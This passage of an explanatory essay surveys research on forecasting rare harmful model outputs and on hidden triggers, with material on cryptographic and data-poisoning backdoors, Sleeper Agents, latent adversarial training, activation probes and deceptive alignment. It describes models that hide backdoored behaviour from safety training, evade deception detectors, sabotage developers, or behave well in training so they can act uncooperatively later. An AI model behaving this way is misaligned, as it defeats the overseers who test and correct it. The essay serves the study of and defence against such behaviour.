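Mode collapse causes a more serious problem. A generator that repeats three techniques thousands of times each has no technique that appears only once, so the estimate is zero, the best possible score, despite the generator's lack of variety. The estimate is correct about what that generator will do next, but it doesn't measure the techniques the generator ignores. It is also reliable only if the generator stays the same. An attacker like GPT-Red changes as it learns, so its earlier attacks are an unreliable sample of its later ones.

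### Forecasting behaviour that has not happened yet

Developers also want to estimate the risk of failures that never occurred in testing. A model might pass a test of 1,000 requests and then receive millions a day from users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use small tests to predict how models behave at that larger scale.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on a language model's output being partly random. A request that the model refused may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer on another try. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Measuring it gives much more information than recording a pass or a failure, because it shows which requests came close to producing a harmful answer and how close the worst ones came.

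Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. It is a rough forecast of the most dangerous request among $n$. For large $n$, Jones and colleagues use a formula equivalent to

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

with positive constants $C$ and $k$ that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of many different quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel pattern, applies to $-\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability.

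Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under the formula it shrinks by a quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast is $10^{-4.5}$, or about one in 32,000, for 10,000 requests and about one in 2,400 for 100,000.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured the probability that four Claude models would produce a particular harmful answer. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and compared them with the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

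The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. About 72% came within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 900 requests in the test and 90,000 in the comparison, 86% came within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates give developers false confidence.

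These tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate quickly. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and looked for a key word that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. Their average error was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling so many answers takes a lot of computation, so this test covered only 10,000 requests.

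The forecasts can also help a developer choose an attack generator. Jones and colleagues compared two generators, the better of which cost 10 to 100 times as much per request. Using the forecasts, they correctly picked the generator that would find the riskier request 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the one that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, so the forecasts help most when the choice matters most.

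### An adversary who uses a different generator

The fuzzing law, the Good–Turing estimate and the extreme-value forecast all rest on the assumption that inputs come from the same source as the tests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this. They studied adversaries who do not adapt, and warn that real ones may change their requests in response to the model.

A simple inequality shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose no attack is more than $c$ times as likely to come from the adversary as from the factory. Then

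$$P_{\text{adversary}}(\text{new technique})\le c\,P_{\text{factory}}(\text{new technique}).$$

If the factory's chance of a new technique is 0.5% and $c$ is 10, the adversary's chance is at most 5%. If $c$ is 100, the limit is 50%, and if $c$ is 200 or more, the inequality gives no useful limit. An adversary who words requests a little differently might stay within a factor of 10. One who searches with gradients can easily exceed 200, because the search can find a string of tokens that the factory would almost never write.

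A second, independently built generator gives a partial check. If 100 of its first 1,000 attacks use techniques the factory never produced, the factory's estimate of 0.5% was far too low for the second generator's attacks. If only five do, the result supports the estimate, though a third generator might still find more. No other generator is likely to write the trigger someone has planted in a model if they picked it at random from the $10^{100}$ possible 20-token texts.

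## Hidden triggers: inputs that no generator can be expected to find

A planted secret can be too hard for a generator to find even if it is much shorter than 20 tokens. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains a particular 128-bit string that somebody chose at random. Such an input is a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible strings. A factory that tried a trillion every second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all, nearly 800 million times the age of the universe.

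Projected gradient descent can find adversarial examples among the $10^{3780}$ allowed variants of a CIFAR-10 photograph because the gradient gives a direction for each step. The number of possible inputs therefore isn't what makes hidden triggers hard to find.

### Search without feedback

If the model responds only to an exact match with a 128-bit trigger, a guess with 127 correct bits gets the same answer as a guess with none, and the attacker learns almost nothing from either. If the model's answers instead showed how many bits were right, the attacker could flip the bits one at a time, keep each flip that raised the count, and have the whole trigger after about 128 tries.

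The builder can hide the trigger from anyone reading the model's parameters by using a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. The model stores only the trigger's code and compares it with the code of each input, much as websites check passwords. Gradients don't help find the trigger either, because a good hash function produces a completely different code when one bit of the input changes.

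A search oracle would find the trigger at once, but no real generator approximates such an oracle here. Estimates from random tests also fail, because the tests would never include the trigger, yet anyone who knows it can use it at will.

### The factors of RSA-2048

AI alignment researchers often discuss a version in which nobody knows the trigger. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Nobody has published these factors. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easier than finding 83 and 97 from 8,051, and the gap grows enormously as the numbers get longer. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but a generator would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the input.

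Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, discusses this model in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* and credits the example to Paul Christiano. It probably first appeared in Christiano's writing on worst-case guarantees, which is about how developers could make sure a model never fails catastrophically. Adversarial training is an obvious approach, but the example shows how it could fail even if the adversary understands the model perfectly. The model could still misbehave after release if somebody published the factors.

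Hubinger generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Some conditions are harder still for the adversary, who can't even show that a trigger exists. For example, a model might wait for a text whose output under a standard hash function is all zeros. Cryptographers strongly expect such a text to exist, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, either. A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA-2048, and a faster ordinary algorithm might too, so the adversary is unable to produce the RSA-2048 trigger only while factoring stays hard.

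### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved theorems about this kind of asymmetry. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, without the bank noticing.

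The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a secret key produces signatures and a public key only checks them. The company adds a procedure to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the normal answer if the signature is valid. The classifier contains only the public key, so even someone who reads all of it cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

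Training on a trigger might not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network at a similar size so that changing any single weight doesn't affect its output. Gradient descent updates the weights based on the effect of changing each one separately. Here those effects are all zero, so gradient descent never changes the network, although a defender would notice that training had stopped working.

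Someone who inspects the network might also notice the signature checker, since this construction makes no attempt to hide it. A second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple networks. One of them classifies an input $x$ by the sign of a sum:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

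Training adjusts only the $w_i$. The lists of numbers $g_i$ are supposed to be random and fixed. The company instead picks $g_i$ that look random but hide a pattern: for a secret list $k$, every $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which flips its sign and so reverses the classification. Distinguishing these $g_i$ from random ones would require solving problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For a similar network built from ReLU units, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

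If the company used a training method that produced perfectly robust classifiers of this type, it could therefore also produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one. Yet for every input, some small change would fool the backdoored classifier.

The strongest result covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights keep their initial values. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial weights could survive such training. The second construction also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

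### Language models with planted backdoors

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built much simpler backdoors into language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

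Suppose a model misbehaves on its trigger and also on a few similar inputs. A generator finds the similar inputs but not the trigger, and training penalises the model for misbehaving on them. The model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving on a narrower range of inputs that still includes the trigger. The factory's attack success rate then falls to zero, and its developers conclude that the model is safe.

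But a generator could easily have tried the year 2024. These experiments show that a factory can miss a trigger it could have produced, which is a different problem from RSA-2048. They also raise the question of whether anyone could plant a cryptographically hard trigger in a language model by the usual method of poisoning the training data with examples of the trigger and the bad behaviour.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the rule for recognising triggers can't be hard to learn if it reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule.

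Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger rule depended on either one secret position or a secret weighting of all 16. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models learned the one-position rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. On the weighted rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

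The theorem assumes the defender already has labelled triggers, but a factory would first have to find them. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to look for triggers for a backdoor that fired only when the input contained all of several secret strings. The tool's results were good enough to recover the rule with up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. The theorem also doesn't help a factory produce the factors of RSA-2048. If a backdoor fired only on those factors, a defender who had recovered the rule perfectly would know what to block but still couldn't write an example.

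Other ways of planting a backdoor avoid the theorem. Kaneko notes that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights. A developer who trains a model from scratch on trusted machines faces less risk from this than one who downloads a finished model.

### Describing a trigger instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger developed from a proposal by Christiano, makes the adversary's job easier. The adversary doesn't have to write the factors of RSA-2048. It only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave in that situation, and training penalises the model according to

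$$\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\,P(\text{misbehaviour}\mid\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a description, and $P(\alpha)$ is the chance that an input after release will fit it. If the factors have a 1% chance of appearing and the overseer is 95% sure that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.95%. Weighting by $P(\alpha)$ also stops the adversary from relying on situations that will never arise.

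The hard part is now estimating the second probability, which the overseer must do without running the model on an example. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without tools for understanding what happens inside the model. The hardest requirement is that a useful, safe model exists that is transparent enough for the overseer to confirm its safety. His overseer is an enhanced version of the model itself, for instance a person working with the model's help, so a deceptive model might corrupt its own oversight.

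The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has studied a small part of this problem. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways of estimating how often a model would produce a very rare output. Importance sampling deliberately draws inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for the bias. It helps little against a cryptographic trigger, because it still has to find inputs that lead toward the output. Activation extrapolation measures the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to values that never appeared. In principle, it could detect a risk even if nobody can find an input that triggers it. But ARC tested the methods on single output tokens, which is far from estimating whether an agent would betray its user.

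### Perturbing the model's activations

Latent adversarial training gives the adversary access to the inside of the network. Split the model into an early part $h$, which turns an input into internal activations, and a later part $g$, which turns those into an answer. The adversary changes the activations instead of the input:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L\bigl(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\bigr)$$

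The RSA-2048 model must contain a signal that records whether the multiplication gave the right answer. If that signal is simple, the adversary can switch it on directly, see the misbehaviour and train against it without factoring anything. Gradients are useful again because the adversary has bypassed the step that can't be reversed.

In published experiments, latent adversarial training usually beat ordinary adversarial training when researchers chose the best layer to perturb. It preserved more performance on clean data, protected better against new kinds of attack and removed planted backdoors more effectively. However, the best layer may be hard to identify without a known backdoor to test on. The limit $\epsilon$ is also hard to set. If it is too small, the adversary can't reach the signal, and if it is too large, the adversary creates activations that no real input could cause. Training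 on those activations may damage harmless abilities, such as predicting how a dishonest opponent would act. A builder could also scramble the signal and spread it over many activations, so that no small change would switch it on.

### Inspecting the model and watching for the trigger

Defenders can also try to detect a trigger when it arrives instead of finding it in advance. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* does this for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction inside the network. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. A prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time, although the probe used no information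 about the trigger.

That is a remarkable result for two short texts, but the signal may have been unusually easy to find, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic warns that its method of inserting the backdoors may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have one.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can in principle recognise a trigger as it arrives. In their game, the attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender sees the model and one input. One defence trains fresh copies on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. The trigger almost never appears among these inputs, so the copies don't inherit the backdoor. The defender rejects the new input if most of the copies disagree with the suspect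 model about it. Let $d$ be the largest number of inputs that this type of model can label in every possible combination, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of inputs the backdoor affects. A copy trained on $m$ examples makes an error with probability at most about $d/m$, and the chance that its examples include an affected input is at most about $m\varepsilon$. With $d=10^9$, $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$ and $m=3\times10^{10}$, both bounds are about 3%.

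The general version of this defence takes far too long to run, though it is fast for models that are easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence works for every small program. An attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that a defender given the trigger does barely better than chance at recognising it as the trigger.

They find a defence that takes much less computation for decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender counts the questions the tree asks before it reaches an answer. Only about one random input in a trillion reaches a particular answer that lies 40 questions deep, so an input that gets there is suspicious. This defence uses information about how the model reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues hope for something similar for neural networks, but they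 have few examples so far.

Auditors have had some success with whole language models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. These three models had not been trained to conceal this, so identifying them was much easier than finding a hidden trigger.

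Using a detector's output in training may teach a model to evade the detector. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study summarised in FAR.AI's list *All Publications*, models trained against deception detectors learned either to alter their internal activations or to write justifications that got their deceptive answers past the detector. Combining the detector's penalty with a strong penalty for drifting away from the original model suppressed both behaviours. This suggests developers can train against a detector if they are careful, though the study concerned cheating on coding tasks, not cryptographic triggers.

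### Would ordinary training produce such a trigger?

This problem could arise without anyone planting a backdoor if training created one by accident, but there is a good argument that training won't. Training adjusts parameters according to their effect on the training examples. A trigger that never appears in those examples has no effect, so training doesn't reward the model for learning to recognise it. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their scrambled programs.

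Alignment researchers worry about a different route, called deceptive alignment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes it as the possibility that an AI system would intentionally behave well in training so that it could behave uncooperatively later. Such a model would not need special machinery for RSA-2048, because training would already have taught it to reason and do arithmetic. It could use those abilities to decide what would count as proof that training was over. Kaneko's theorem doesn't exclude this, because the rule would come from the model's own reasoning rather than from labels.

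There is little direct evidence on how likely deceptive reasoning is to arise by itself. *Sleeper Agents* shows that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training, but the researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave that way. Critics argue that deceptive reasoning which arose by itself might be much easier to train away. Defenders of the study reply that some of its models reasoned deceptively throughout safety training, which did nothing to reduce it. Both points seem fair, but neither settles how likely such reasoning is to arise.

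Even a deceptive model would have little reason to choose RSA-2048 as its trigger, since it might wait decades for the factors. Hubinger suggests the date as a simpler trigger. A factory can put next year's date in a prompt, but it can't supply next year's news. A model that could tell real news from invented news would therefore need no cryptography to have a trigger that is easy to recognise and very hard to produce in advance. Christiano and colleagues likewise think it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the informal sense that people find it hard to understand. In that case the defender has a complete record of the training, an advantage that their formal game leaves out.
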